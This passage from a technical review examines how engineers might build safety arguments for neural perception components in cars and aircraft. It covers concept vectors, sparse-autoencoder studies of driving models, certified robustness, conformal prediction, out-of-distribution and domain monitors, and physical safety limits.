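∇f(x) lists how strongly the output responds to each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and ∇f(x) = (0.5, 0.25). Then S = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.5, so moving the activations by 0.1 towards "head" raises the pedestrian score by about 0.05. If S is close to zero, small changes in this direction hardly affect the output for that image.

The same test could expose the detector that relies on bags. Engineers would fit a vector for "bag" and find that S was large and positive in pictures of pedestrians. But they would have to think of bags first, as they would when planning test data.

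### Body parts and the ISO 26262 argument

In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), Schwalbe, then at the car supplier Continental, applied the method to photographs of people. She looked for representations of legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes in two image classifiers and a larger object detector, Mask R-CNN. She applied each body part's concept vector at every position in a layer, which produced a rough map of where that part was in the picture.

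The maps were generally good, except for hands and feet in the two smaller networks. The concept vectors were also related in plausible ways, with "hand" close to "arm", "foot" close to "leg", and "eye" the most different from the rest. Schwalbe then checked whether the networks represent distant people differently from near ones, which could be dangerous if one representation were worse. A single vector per body part worked about equally well for people of different sizes. However, she had excluded very small figures, including the most distant pedestrians. The result also concerns only how the networks represent body parts, so it does not show that they detect people equally well at every distance.

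Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, explain how a safety case could use such findings. They are concerned that neural networks are prone to systematic faults that the methods recommended by ISO 26262 hardly detect. If engineers can assign human concepts to a network's internal activity, they can treat the network as several smaller modules and formally check some properties. An earlier working paper, *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*, adds that engineers could then write requirements using these concepts. Schwalbe's review gives the example of a rule that eyes usually belong to something that can move. A detector that registered eyes but reported no movable object would violate this rule, and an engineer could check for violations without fully defining "pedestrian".

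This would partly restore walkthroughs, which Salay and Czarnecki listed among the methods lost with learned components. But Schwalbe and Schels demonstrated the concept analysis only on a minimal example. A rule about eyes also constrains the detector only where the concept vector finds eyes correctly, so mistakes in finding eyes carry over into the check.

### Whether the same concept gives the same direction twice

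An assessor who repeats the analysis should get a similar vector. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, tested this in three object detectors and three image classifiers. They fitted each concept vector 15 times from different starting conditions and scored the result as

stability = separability × consistency

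Separability is how well the vectors distinguish the concept from other concepts, measured by the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Consistency is the average cosine of the angle between vectors from different runs. It equals 1 if they all point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles on average.

For the detectors, the concepts were "legs", "head" and "torso". In one detector, YOLOv5, the average cosine was between 0.35 and 0.71 depending on the layer, or angles of roughly 70° to 45°. The vectors became much more consistent when the researchers first averaged the activations over all positions in the image, which raised the cosine to between 0.86 and 0.98, or about 31° to 11°.

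Vectors that classified well were not always consistent. In one layer, the vectors without averaging had an F1 score of 0.94 but an average cosine of 0.66, which gives a stability of 0.62. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in whole networks. Several directions separate the examples equally well, and which one the analyst gets depends on chance. Two assessors could both have an accurate "head" vector and still disagree about how much the detector depends on heads.

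Averaging discards where in the picture the concept appears, so an engineer can no longer check that a head is above a torso. The way the researchers built the examples for the detectors also limits the consistency results. They inspected 30 patterns that an automatic method had extracted from YOLOv5, selected three that matched names for body parts, and pasted image patches of them onto random noise. Vectors fitted to such pictures may work less well on images of crowded streets.

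Mikriukov and colleagues recommend assessing stability before using concept vectors in a safety-critical application. They also warn that S can be unreliable in a network's early layers, where tiny changes to the image can alter the gradient, and suggest averaging it over many slightly noisy copies of the image.

### Letting the features emerge

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for concepts without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time, which people can then inspect. Researchers use it because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the units hard to name.

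The autoencoder has two steps. An encoder E calculates a strength for every feature from the activations x and keeps only the k largest. A decoder D adds the kept features together in proportion to their strengths z:

z = TopK(E(x)), x̂ = Dz

Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to the original, by minimising the average of

‖x − x̂‖²

Some versions keep all the features but penalize their total strength, which has a similar effect. People then look at the inputs that most strongly activate a feature and try to name the feature.

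This objective rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features. It doesn't refer to human categories or give extra weight to activity that affects the model's decision, so experiments are needed to test whether the features have human names and whether they affect the decision.

### What one driving model's features contain

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on an end-to-end driving model. The model receives an image from a front camera, the car's motion over the last four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses one. The autoencoder could use at most 24 of its 384 features at a time.

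The researchers grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes and got four groups. One was most active when the car was going straight slowly or standing still, one when it was going straight fast, one when it was turning left and one when it was turning right. They used these groups to infer the intended route in each scene and were right 98.3% of the time.

The route instruction was one of the model's inputs, so this result is weaker than it seems. The features show that the instruction was still present after several layers of processing, but not that the model recognised a turn from the road. Accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures and the overall accuracy imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight ahead, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often. The result is still a useful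 check of the method, which recovered a known input without any labels.

To find out how much the features depend on the camera, the team ran the model on 9,000 images, pairing each with all three instructions and two artificial motion histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car at steady speed. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input.

| Source of the variation | Share |
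|---|---|
| Camera image alone | 14.3% |
| Image combined with the instruction, the motion history or both | 18.5% |
| Instruction alone | 26.1% |
| Motion history alone | 24.0% |
| Instruction combined with motion history | 16.9% |

The camera therefore affects about a third of the variation, and the other two thirds would be the same whatever was on the road. These shares depend on the chosen inputs, which included unlikely combinations, such as an instruction to turn left where there is no junction. They also don't measure importance for safety. A feature that responds only to a child in the road would add little to the total variation, but it might determine whether the car brakes.

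#### Editing the picture and editing the feature

Gagvani and colleagues also edited camera images while keeping the other inputs fixed. They used software to change traffic lights from green to red, for example, or to insert pedestrians and stop signs. In one scene, changing a light to red strongly altered a few features and changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. In another, adding a clearly visible stop sign barely shortened the path. The software sometimes introduced errors, as when it inserted an oddly placed stop sign and deleted the parked cars.

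If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become stronger when a red light appears, and strengthening it by hand should make the model brake. The team compared these two effects for the features that responded most to each edit. The directions of the effects agreed in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance if either direction were equally likely. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. A few features controlled the output much more reliably. Strengthening one of them increased braking in every scene where the researchers tried it, but they had chosen it as the best of all the features for increasing braking.

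An engineer who saw a feature activate at red traffic lights would therefore have little reason to conclude that it makes the car stop. The evaluation was also open-loop, meaning that the researchers examined planned paths without letting the car follow them. In a closed loop, braking too late changes the next image, which may activate other features.

The team found one practical use for the features. Using them to correct the model's choice among its proposed paths reduced the average position error by 3.44%. Making the same correction with the original activity instead achieved 80% of that improvement, so most of the benefit didn't depend on having features that people can inspect.

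### Suppressing features to improve driving

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tried to repair a driving model by suppressing features. They worked mainly with GTRS, a model that scores possible paths separately for qualities such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. They inserted an autoencoder just before this scoring and measured how each of its features influenced each score. One feature negatively influenced several scores, and two others were closely related to it. They set all three to zero and tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives to evaluate planned paths.

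| Measure (higher is better) | Autoencoder, nothing suppressed | Three features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Keeping to the direction of traffic | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
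| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Without an autoencoder, the model scored 0.524 overall, so the repaired version was also better than the original. Much of the change seems to come from more cautious driving, since the car made less progress but stayed on the road more often. That trade-off may well be good, but engineers can make a planner more cautious without knowing anything about its features.

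Two omissions weaken the conclusion that the researchers found and removed a specific cause of bad driving. They do not describe using separate data to choose the features, so the choice may partly fit the recordings on which they measured the improvement. They also do not report a comparison with suppressing three random features. That comparison would be valuable because the score varied considerably between autoencoders. With nothing suppressed, it ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 across five autoencoders of the same basic type, a larger difference than the improvement from suppressing the three chosen features.

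Motzkus and Bernhard chose the three features by their effect on the scores and do not explain what any of them represents, so the repair also did not rely on translating them into human terms. An engineer could record the change in a safety case as a modification with measured results, but could not say in which situations the old behaviour was dangerous.

#### Dependencies that an engineer can check

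Other findings in the same study are more useful for locating a mismatch. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour, so a single human category was spread over several learned ones. Some of these features also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a close car in front is often at a junction in the training data.

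This suggests comparing how the model responds to red lights with and without a car in front, a test that engineers working only from a list of road conditions might not design. If the model runs significantly more red lights when the road ahead is empty, the engineers have found a hazard. If it doesn't, the dependence may be harmless. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report such a test.

In iPad, a second driving model, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, and the researchers found that the camera had no measurable influence on the output. A safety case might list the rear camera as a source of information about approaching traffic, and this finding would give an assessor good reason to challenge that claim. The finding does not depend on how anyone interprets the features.

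### When a name covers only part of what the model uses

A feature can have a reasonable name and still account for very little of the model's decision. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) gives a clear example from a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft in photographs. The network has no role in flying or air traffic control, but the experiment tests an assumption that a safety argument would have to rely on.

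Sharma selected eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpit regions and passenger windows. Blurring the part of the picture to which a feature responded most strongly, along with its surroundings, changed the network's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for blurring a random region. Setting the feature to zero throughout the network's final feature map, with the picture left intact, never changed the answer.

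The features therefore pointed to regions that mattered, but the network did not depend on any single feature. It probably spread the evidence from each region over many features. An engineer who removed a "landing gear" feature and saw no effect might conclude that the network doesn't use landing gear, even though other features still carry the information.

The names were also only approximately right. "Landing gear" was too broad a name for one feature, because the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s, and also too narrow, because some of those patches showed the area around the engine. People assign these names by looking at the strongest examples, which reveal little about what the feature does at moderate strength on ordinary images. Sharma examined only eight hand-picked features in one network, so the result does not show how common such imprecise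 names are.

The autoencoder can also lose important information before anyone names its features. One autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard trained preserved 98.1% of the variation in the driving model's activity, but the driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.418 when the model used this reconstruction. The missing 1.9%, or the small distortions that came with it, evidently affected the choice of path. A high reconstruction figure is therefore poor evidence that the features contain everything relevant to safety. Motzkus and Bernhard add that naming every feature is generally not feasible, so some of what the autoencoder does capture also goes uninterpreted.

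*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work internally, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using these methods for safety. Hewitt and colleagues' warning about the "sentiment neuron" also applies here. The danger is greater in a safety case because a reader may see only a concept's name and not the images behind it.

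Translating only some of a model's features into human concepts can still reveal a defect. Engineers who find that a driving model ignores its rear camera can act on this even if they understand nothing else about the model. But if they name 200 features and find nothing suspicious, there may still be a defect in the features they have not named. Inspection is therefore better suited to challenging a safety case than to supporting a claim that the model has no dangerous dependence.

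### Training a model to use human concepts

Engineers can build human concepts into a model rather than look for them after training. A concept bottleneck model has a layer in which each unit learns to represent one human concept, and the model uses only these units to make its decision. For example, a pedestrian detector might first estimate whether an image contains a head, legs, a wheelchair or a pushchair, then use these estimates to decide whether a person is there. Engineers could write a requirement for each concept and correct a wrong estimate to see how the decision changes.

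The method requires people to list the concepts in advance and label examples of each one, which is difficult where the relevant cues are hard to specify. If the list omits something useful, the model can't use it. This could reduce accuracy, as it did when Ilyas and colleagues removed from their training data the patterns that people can't interpret. Mikriukov and colleagues describe an extension in which the model also learns concepts without labels, to capture what the human list misses. This may recover information, but it also brings back features that have no human name.

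A labelled unit may not match its label. The unit for "wheelchair" learns from examples, as the whole detector would, and could respond instead to the pavement ramps where most wheelchairs in the training pictures appear. The bottleneck divides one possible mismatch into several smaller ones that engineers can test separately, which is an advantage when the concepts are few and easy to label.

A looser approach, which needs no fixed list of concepts, trains a model on people's judgements of similarity, such as which of three pictures is the odd one out. The aim is for the model to represent two pictures as similar when people find them similar. Collecting enough judgements takes many participants, and most of their judgements will concern common objects. Good average agreement would therefore be weak evidence that the model matches people's judgements of a rare group of road users. Another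 reason for caution is that Athreya and Malladi found that models that resembled people on one visual task often did not on another.

### What would make such a finding safety evidence

Before citing a feature in a safety case, an engineer would have to test whether its name is accurate on new images that nobody selected for their effect on the feature. For a "pedestrian" feature, these should include people who are easy to overlook, such as wheelchair users, and objects that people might mistake for pedestrians. The tests should also cover moderate activity, since a distant object may activate the feature only weakly.

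The engineer would then have to show how much of the decision the named features explain. Schwalbe describes a proposed way to measure this completeness by inserting a layer that contains only the named concepts and checking whether the model still performs as well. A safety case would need separate results for rare and hazardous situations, because an average would hide them.

Causal claims need interventions with controls, and Sharma's comparison with random regions and random features is a good example. The driving studies would be stronger if they used one set of scenes to choose features and another to measure the effect of changing them. Tests of driving systems should also run in a closed loop, because a change that improves one planned path may have a different effect once the car follows it.

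The finding also has to be repeatable. Barez and colleagues list several known failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that change from one training run to the next, and Gagvani and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders with only one random seed. After any retraining, engineers have to repeat the analysis or show that the relevant features have not changed.

Finally, an assessor can use a clean inspection as evidence in conservative Bayesian inference only if they can justify a number for how much confidence it deserves. Researchers could support that number by inspecting many models, recording which ones passed, and measuring their failure rates in operation or in very large independent tests. None of the driving or aircraft studies reports such data.

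## Tests of safety margins and monitors

Engineers who cannot list a model's categories still have to decide how much room to leave for its mistakes. For a car that must stop for pedestrians, they can express this safety margin as a distance. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, needs half a second to react once its detector reports a person, and then brakes at 6 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, it stops within

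d = v·t + v²/(2a)

The car takes about 23 metres to stop: 6.9 metres before the brakes take hold and 16.1 metres while braking. If the detector recognises the person one second late, the car travels almost 14 metres further. It would then hit someone standing 23 metres away at about 46 km/h, having slowed from about 50 km/h.

Engineers can allow for such a delay without knowing its cause. At 35 km/h, the same car stops within 23 metres even if recognition comes a second late. The lower speed allows for any weakness in the detector that delays recognition by up to a second, including weaknesses that come from categories humans have no name for. But the delay may be longer than a second. A detector that recognises people by their bags may recognise someone who has no bag two seconds late, or never. Engineers therefore need to limit the detector's error in advance, or to notice during operation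 that an error has become likely.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that a network's answer cannot change for any input close enough to a given one. If f(x) is the answer for input x, the proof supplies a radius r such that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. One way to find r starts from the lead g(x), the amount by which the score of the winning answer exceeds the score of the runner-up. If engineers can show that no answer's lead over another changes by more than L per unit of distance, the answer stays the same within

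r = g(x)/L

A lead of 2 and an L of 4 give a radius of 0.5. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no test can do, and holds whatever features the network uses. How much it helps with safety depends on what the distance represents.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is a favourable case. Researchers have built experimental neural networks for it that take only five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. In 2017, Katz and others tested a program called Reluplex on these networks. Given a property, the program tries to prove it or find an input that violates it. Engineers can write these properties in the language of the specification, for example that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is near, straight ahead and approaching. A radius of 100 metres in the distance input is a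 safety margin in the ordinary sense, because engineers can compare it with the distance sensor's error. The network's learned categories are regions in a space of five physical quantities, so engineers can map them.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, brightening the whole picture by δ moves it a distance of δ·√150,528, or about 388δ. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers a uniform change in brightness of at most 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The same radius allows a single value to change by half its range. The certificate therefore covers a speck that nobody would notice, but it doesn't cover the change in brightness when a cloud passes. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much a scene has changed, which is why Hu and colleagues based their requirement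 on the changes that people tolerate.

Researchers can also certify a network against a specified change, such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, which has one or two parameters instead of 150,000. An engineer can interpret the resulting margins, but somebody has to specify the change first.

Like the stability requirement of Hu and colleagues, a certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right.

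### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a promised rate. Engineers run the finished model on n labelled calibration examples that it did not see in training. They give each example a score for how badly the correct label fits the model's output, sort the scores from low to high, and use the score in position

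k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as a threshold. Here ε is the error rate they are willing to accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th score. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to land in any position among theirs, so the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

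This reasoning holds whatever features the model uses. A planner can use the sets of possible labels cautiously, for instance by treating an object as a pedestrian whenever its set includes "pedestrian". But a poor model produces large sets, and the car then brakes for many things that are not people.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, though. Suppose people in wheelchairs make up 2% of inputs, and their sets contain the right label only 40% of the time. The guarantee of 95% overall still holds if the sets for all other inputs contain the right label 96.1% of the time, because 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.961 ≈ 0.95. Errors on people in wheelchairs account for only 1.2 of the 5 percentage points of permitted error.

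Engineers can calibrate separately for a group they can identify, but not for one that nobody has discovered. A 95% promise requires at least 19 calibration examples from the group, because with fewer the position k lies beyond the end of the list and every set has to contain all labels. In operation, the system must also detect that an input belongs to the group before it can apply the group's threshold, which is difficult when the problem is that it fails to recognise the group.

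### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks during operation whether a learned component is still reliable. Many monitors look for distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. Researchers call this check out-of-distribution detection.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review these methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They illustrate the kinds of gap in what a model has learned with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the detector's operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from the few training images of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because developers chose the training settings with the best average score. Comparing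 inputs with the training data can reveal the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it gives no grounds for flagging a sign that the data covered and the model did not learn.

The review also distinguishes changes in how inputs look from changes in what they mean. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the correct label for each input, p(y|x), does not. Night-time images cause a covariate shift for a detector trained on daytime images, and so does a loose camera mounting. Street lamps that flicker too fast for people to see would also cause one. In a semantic shift, a new class appears or people redefine an old one.

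Some detectors use the monitored model's own features, which saves computing time but makes the monitor depend on the model. Hodge and colleagues contrast these with algorithms that engineers wrap around the model and can develop specifically for detection. One common design is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which reproduces unfamiliar images badly. The pedestrian-braking system SMIRK uses one as its monitor. The review also cites a comparison in which Humblot-Renaux and others tested 20 detection algorithms with unreliable training labels. Detection became clearly worse overall, and many of the algorithms could not distinguish familiar images that the model had misclassified from unfamiliar ones.

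#### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Inputs that differ from the training data and inputs that the model gets wrong are different sets, as Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a model f as

D(f) = { x : f(x) is correct }

and call an input outside this set out of model scope. The scope belongs to one particular model, whereas familiarity depends only on the training data. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and it may fail on one that closely resembles its training examples.

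Any cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also arbitrary. In one experiment, a network classified 93.7% of small test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the researchers doubled the brightness factor and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. A monitor that rejected every picture at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how much protection a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would give. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate the detector's decisions. They ran 54 tests, pairing each of two network designs with 27 collections of unfamiliar images. The images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained deliberate attacks. With new kinds of object, where the detector should do best, it still missed more than 7% of the model's errors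 in most tests. It missed a larger share with altered images and attacks.

Even this result probably overstates the detector's value, because unfamiliar images made up a large part of each test. Suppose a model is right on 94% of familiar inputs, and one input in 1,000 shows something new, which it always gets wrong. In 100,000 inputs, it makes 100 errors on new objects and 5,994 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of new objects would catch under 2% of all errors. It might still be worth having if the new objects include the most dangerous ones, but an engineer could not treat it as general protection against category mismatch.

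The study also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were tested on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors. A supplier's good score on detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that its monitor will catch mistakes. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) accordingly judges monitors by whether they reject wrong answers, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

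Engineers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including examples that the model still gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those examples out, a simple monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, a small but statistically significant gain, and its alarms were about as accurate as before. For one network, this meant leaving out 127 of 50,000 training images.

#### Three monitors for one runway detector

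*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows how different monitors can work in series. Its example is an aircraft that lands by camera and has to find the runway in the image.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within a standard approach | Fog or darkness, because the data contains no weather records |
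| Out of distribution | Whether brightness, saturation, variety of grey tones and amount of edges are within the usual range for training images | Unusual content in a picture with ordinary values |
| Out of model scope | Whether values in the network's last layer resemble those for correct detections | Wrong detections with typical internal values |

Only the last of these monitors depends on what the network has learned. To prepare it, Dario and colleagues collect the network's internal values for correct detections on training images and enclose them in boxes. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm when values fall outside every box. They evaluate all three monitors by counting the dangerous images each one rejects, the dangerous images it lets through, and the safe images it rejects. Without the last count, a monitor that rejected every image would look perfect.

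During preparation, Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images in the training set lay inside the approach limits that defined the domain. They removed the rest. Otherwise, the out-of-distribution monitor would have learned to treat approaches outside those limits as normal.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that relies more directly on learned categories. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) names three things to monitor: the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the model's internal picture of the scene. Engineers would first establish which internal features the landing model uses to estimate position. If those features were absent for an image, the system would discard the estimate, even if the image looked normal and the model reported high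 confidence.

A monitor that checks for the expected features could catch a failure that no list of weather conditions would predict. But problems with those features also affect the monitor. If the model relies partly on tyre marks and they appear on a taxiway, the monitor finds the expected features and raises no alarm. Sharma's aircraft study gives another reason for caution, because its network used many features and no single one was necessary.

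### An operating domain drawn from data

Engineers usually write the operational design domain first and then collect data to match. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reverse the order in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Their method starts from records of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Each record is an anchor point, a list of numbers such as altitude and speed. The affinity of a new condition x to anchor point i is

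αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

where k runs over the recorded quantities and wᵢₖ is a width that says how far the anchor's influence reaches. Affinity is 1 at the anchor itself. With a single quantity, it falls to 0.61 at a distance of one width and to 0.01 at three. The method combines all N anchors into

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

and counts x as inside the domain if

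α(x) ≥ ζ

for some threshold ζ. For example, a condition with affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors has a combined affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The method sets each anchor's width from the data. Anchors with close neighbours get a width of √(ln N) times the typical gap between neighbours, enough to join them into one region. Isolated anchors get much narrower widths, so a stray record covers only a small area. If engineers also have records of forbidden conditions, the method shrinks the most influential anchors until each of these records has a very low affinity.

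Conformal calibration sets the threshold to limit false alarms. With a limit of 10%, a new record from the same source as the calibration data has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the domain. This guarantee does not limit how many unsuitable conditions the domain includes.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for two experimental parts of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. One part advises on vertical manoeuvres and the other on horizontal ones. They knew the correct domain for both, so they could check the result on a million artificial conditions.

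| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Share of all test conditions that were in the true domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of accepted conditions that were in the true domain | over 99% | over 99% |
| Share of the true domain's test conditions that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method rarely accepted a wrong condition, but it rejected 41% and 54% of the valid ones, far more than the 10% budget seems to allow. The budget applies only to conditions like those in the records, which did not cover large parts of the true domain. A system confined to the conditions the method accepted would be cautious and often unavailable.

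In a further test, the researchers removed one region from the vertical data and treated it as forbidden. A simpler method, which encloses all the points in the smallest shape without dents or holes, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples of the forbidden conditions. The affinity method was less dependable when data was sparse. In an artificial test with five quantities, the derived domain overlapped the true one by at most 3% with a fixed threshold and the standard rule for widths, but by up to 59% with narrower widths.

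The axes of this domain are still conditions that people chose to record. If nobody records whether pedestrians carry bags, the derived domain cannot exclude pedestrians without bags. The method also never runs the learned component, so two networks with quite different categories would receive the same domain. Christensen and colleagues say that the domain reflects where data is dense, not where operation is safe, and that it includes unsafe conditions present in the records.

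Engineers can use simulated failures to make the description of a system's operating domain reflect how the component behaves. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) fits a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to records of simulated runs of an automated valet-parking system. The rules can tighten limits that engineers first set by judgement. One rule, which few people would have guessed, puts the car outside its domain when vehicle lighting rises above about 60 lux, for certain values of fog and sun angle.

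Such a rule may point to a learned category or to a quirk of the simulator. The published rules also contradict each other for some conditions, including some at 60 km/h in light rain, so engineers would have to check them before using them. The tree can divide the runs only by quantities that someone supplied.

### Flight tests of a domain monitor

Monitoring a domain described in human terms can still help considerably. Another DLR team, Torens, Jünger and colleagues, flight-tested this in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025). The intended use is an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. The test used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people. The drone carried a camera and a small neural network that marked every person it detected.

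The researchers set the network's domain using the available training data and engineering judgement. It covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, inside a fenced-off area of an airfield. On several of the twelve flights, they deliberately broke these limits, for example by flying the drone at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 images from the flights.

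| | All flights | Within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were real mannequins | 74% | 96% |
| Share of mannequins that the network detected | 51% | 87% |

Limits defined in human terms worked here because height, speed and angle affect how a person looks from above, and ordinary sensors measure them well. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the domain, and the monitor offers no protection against those misses because height, speed and angle were all within the limits. Some of the improvement also comes from the other flights having gone far outside the limits, so a monitor would help less on flights that stray only slightly.

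On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. They compared four properties of the images with those from normal flights. Brightness, saturation and variety of grey tones hardly differed. The amount of edges was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so a threshold between these values would have separated them perfectly. If the team had monitored only the other three properties, it would probably have missed the tape. The team had chosen all four after interviewing experts in machine perception, so detecting the blur depended on someone thinking to include edges.

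The tests did not cover everything from the alarm to a safe landing. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, and it ran on the same hardware as the network, although certification would require separate hardware. Torens and colleagues leave the response to a pilot, who sees a warning light and the camera image. They point out that a false alarm is harmless only while the aircraft can still land elsewhere. An air taxi that has used up its alternative landing sites and its battery reserve can't keep rejecting the landing pad.

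The monitor is also safety equipment. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how monitors were built into electric aircraft from the manufacturer Volocopter. The team had to follow strict aeronautical standards because the aircraft's safety depended on the monitor working. This is feasible when the monitor checks rules about height and speed, but if the monitor were itself a neural network, engineers would again lack a specification for it.

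### Limits in physical quantities

Engineers can also limit what the network can make the vehicle do, instead of trying to judge whether the network is right. Torens and colleagues describe ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for this approach. The aircraft is controlled by a complex function that nobody can fully assure in advance. A simpler safety monitor checks the function's outputs, and a switch hands control to a recovery function if those outputs would take the aircraft beyond set limits. The categories inside the complex function then don't matter, provided that the limits are right, the monitor detects a violation in time and the recovery function works.

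In a car, the monitor could use the stopping-distance formula. It would brake whenever anything in the car's path came closer than

v·t + v²/(2a) + a reserve

Radar and laser sensors measure distance without classifying the object, so the rule stops the car for a wheelchair user, a fallen tree or something that fits no known category. As in the pump controller, the hazard, the limit and the measurement all concern the same quantity. Engineers must still choose the braking rate carefully, because on a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s² the car needs 39 metres to stop instead of 23. But they can measure grip, or assume the worst case, without knowing anything about the network.

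Applying the rule on a real road still requires categories. Radar and laser sensors also detect spray, steam and drifting plastic bags, and braking hard for these on a motorway can cause a crash. Engineers therefore filter the measurements, but the filter is itself a classifier and can discard a person. The rule also doesn't cover a child on the pavement who is about to run into the road. A car that treated every object beside its path as about to move would make little progress, so it has to distinguish children from other objects.

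The position estimate from an aircraft-landing network is relatively easy to check physically, because satellite navigation measures the same thing in another way. No equally simple instrument can detect whether a person is lying on the landing pad. Dario and colleagues argue more generally that redundant observation is hard to arrange for computer vision because there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

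#### Whether the checks fail independently

The protection that a checker adds depends on how often it fails when the network has already failed:

P(both fail) = P(network fails) × P(checker fails, given that the network has failed)

The last factor can be far larger than the checker's overall failure rate, as with the two detectors that failed on the same rare group.

Engineers can measure the last factor without knowing the network's categories by collecting obstacles that the network missed and testing the checker on them. If the checker catches all of 299 independent misses, the zero-failure bound supports a figure of at most 1%, at 95% confidence. The collected misses should resemble those that occur on the road, but engineers have only the ones that somebody discovered. The collection therefore leaves out any group of obstacles that both the network and the test team overlooked.

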